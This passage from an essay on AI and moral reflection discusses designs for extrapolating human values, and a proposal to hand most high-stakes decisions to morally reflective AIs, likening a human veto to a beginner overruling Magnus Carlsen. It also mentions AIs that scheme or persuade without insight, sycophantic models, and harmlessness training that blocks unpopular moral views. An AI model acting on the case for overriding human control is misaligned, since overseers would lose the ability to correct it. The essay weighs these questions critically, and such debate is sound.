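A longer period would keep every cause in the table, including the participation of the excluded people, but the delay would harm those same people. At its average rate of increase after 1988, American support for same-sex marriage would have taken about 23 years to reach a majority, and many couples who wanted to marry died before they could.

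Yudkowsky suggested a rule that might reduce such harms, although he soon doubted whether to include it. His AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and would listen especially carefully for "no". This is sensible protection against reckless changes. But in 1988 the law already excluded same-sex couples from marriage, so the rule would have made it easier for opponents to block same-sex marriage than for supporters to introduce it.

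Waiting could also fail because some people do not want to reflect. Althaus names malevolence and ideological fanaticism in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. A fanatic might regard giving up his beliefs as the greatest possible evil and use his AI to make the world fit them. Dai worries about a milder version, in which ordinary people ask an AI to help them become more moral, by which they mean having fewer doubts.

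For same-sex marriage, a deliberating group looks like the best of the four designs. If it had good information, gay members and much more than a weekend, it would keep most of the influences that gave people reasons to change their minds. A full simulation would mainly add pressures and accidents, and it could be horrifying. Slavery is a harder case, because the group would have needed enslaved members, and people like the clerk might have listened to them without caring. Decades of simulated conflict might have changed him, but decades of simulated propaganda for the other side might have changed him too.

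### Leaving the reasoning to the AI

All four designs use an AI to find out what people would want. It could instead work out for itself what is right. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that they should be AIs whose values can change in response to moral arguments. (The name is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay in his own name, so to speak, as a guest of the research group Forethought.)

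He argues that people did not evolve to be good, but developers could in principle make an AI as compassionate and honest as they liked. He also argues that a superintelligent AI would understand difficult decisions better than people do, and could make them quickly enough to keep up with very fast technological change.

Bentham's Bulldog objects to keeping people in charge with AIs as advisers, because he thinks people would ignore the advice that mattered most, much as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong usually go on eating it. The errors that remain in a society also tend to be those its members least want to correct. He grants that AI advisers would have saved past societies from some of their worst mistakes, but expects many others would have persisted. He compares a human veto over a wise AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

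He would hand over power only with strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming. They would also need to have consistent preferences, show great philosophical ability, remain willing to revise their values, and have a record of good decisions when less was at stake. If the handover came early, he would want people to have a legal way to take power back. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with more distant resources.

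He answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that future digital minds could vastly outnumber humans, so keeping humans in charge might disenfranchise far more beings. This is a fair point if those minds have interests of their own, but it supports giving them a voice more than it supports trusting their moral conclusions.

The proposal also faces the problem of extrapolation. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to find and follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise to act as a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. Each theory would get seats in proportion to the number of people who would hold it. To set up that parliament, the AIs would still have to predict where human reflection leads, which means choosing between something like the four designs.

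### Can anyone check the AI's philosophy?

Most of the criticism of the proposal starts from the fact that moral philosophy has no test of skill like chess, where a player can prove he is better than a beginner by winning. *Can AI do philosophy?*, the follow-up essay on Bentham's Bulldog, puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%.

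He describes two ways to do this. In the first, human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning until the AIs were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on the observation that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. In the second, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train AIs with different approaches to reasoning, find out which did best on questions with checkable answers, and ask those AIs about morality.

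According to Forethought's summary of an interview with him, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that repeated self-grading works well enough. A small mistake about what makes an argument good could grow with each generation. Shulman's plan is better protected against this, but an AI that is excellent at physics and forecasting may still start from bad moral intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning might only make an AI consistent, and that the AI might need the right intuitions to begin with. He expects AIs to pick up human intuitions from their training data, but an AI trained on American writing up to 1988 would also have picked up a good deal of contempt for gay people.

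He also considers whether an AI would have to feel pleasure and pain to understand why they matter. In that case, he says, people should build conscious AIs to do the reflecting. This would bring back the moral problem of the simulated society, since an AI that needed experience to understand oppression would have to be oppressed.

Dai is less optimistic about relying on AI in this way. He thinks people need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy itself makes progress, so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing on how to reflect about values. His interview with Forethought covers whether AIs will become much better at coding, mathematics and science while their philosophical competence lags dangerously behind. It also covers AIs that are extremely good at persuasion. An AI that was persuasive but philosophically weak could convince nearly everyone of a moral view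 without any special insight into whether it was true.

### Training models to respect present norms

Developers also have a practical reason to make AIs avoid unpopular moral conclusions. They train models to be harmless and judge harm largely by present standards. A company building a chatbot in the United States in 1850 would probably have trained it not to say that interracial relationships were acceptable. The same training could make an AI useless for finding out whether the company's society was wrong about morality.

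A strange answer may also be a sign that something has gone wrong, so developers cannot solve this by accepting every one. Many British merchants in 1750 would have thought an AI was broken if it told them to free their slaves at once. Forethought's interview with Adelstein raises the possibility that people will keep rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

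When asked, current models can often name taboos that might deserve questioning. But many taboos exist for good reasons, and listing taboos is much easier than telling which ones a wiser society would drop. A model may also question a taboo only because it has learned to give users what they seem to want. Developers could test for this by having users who plainly hope for opposite answers ask the model the same moral question. They could also compare the released model with a copy that had no harmlessness training, and have people examine the arguments wherever the two disagree.
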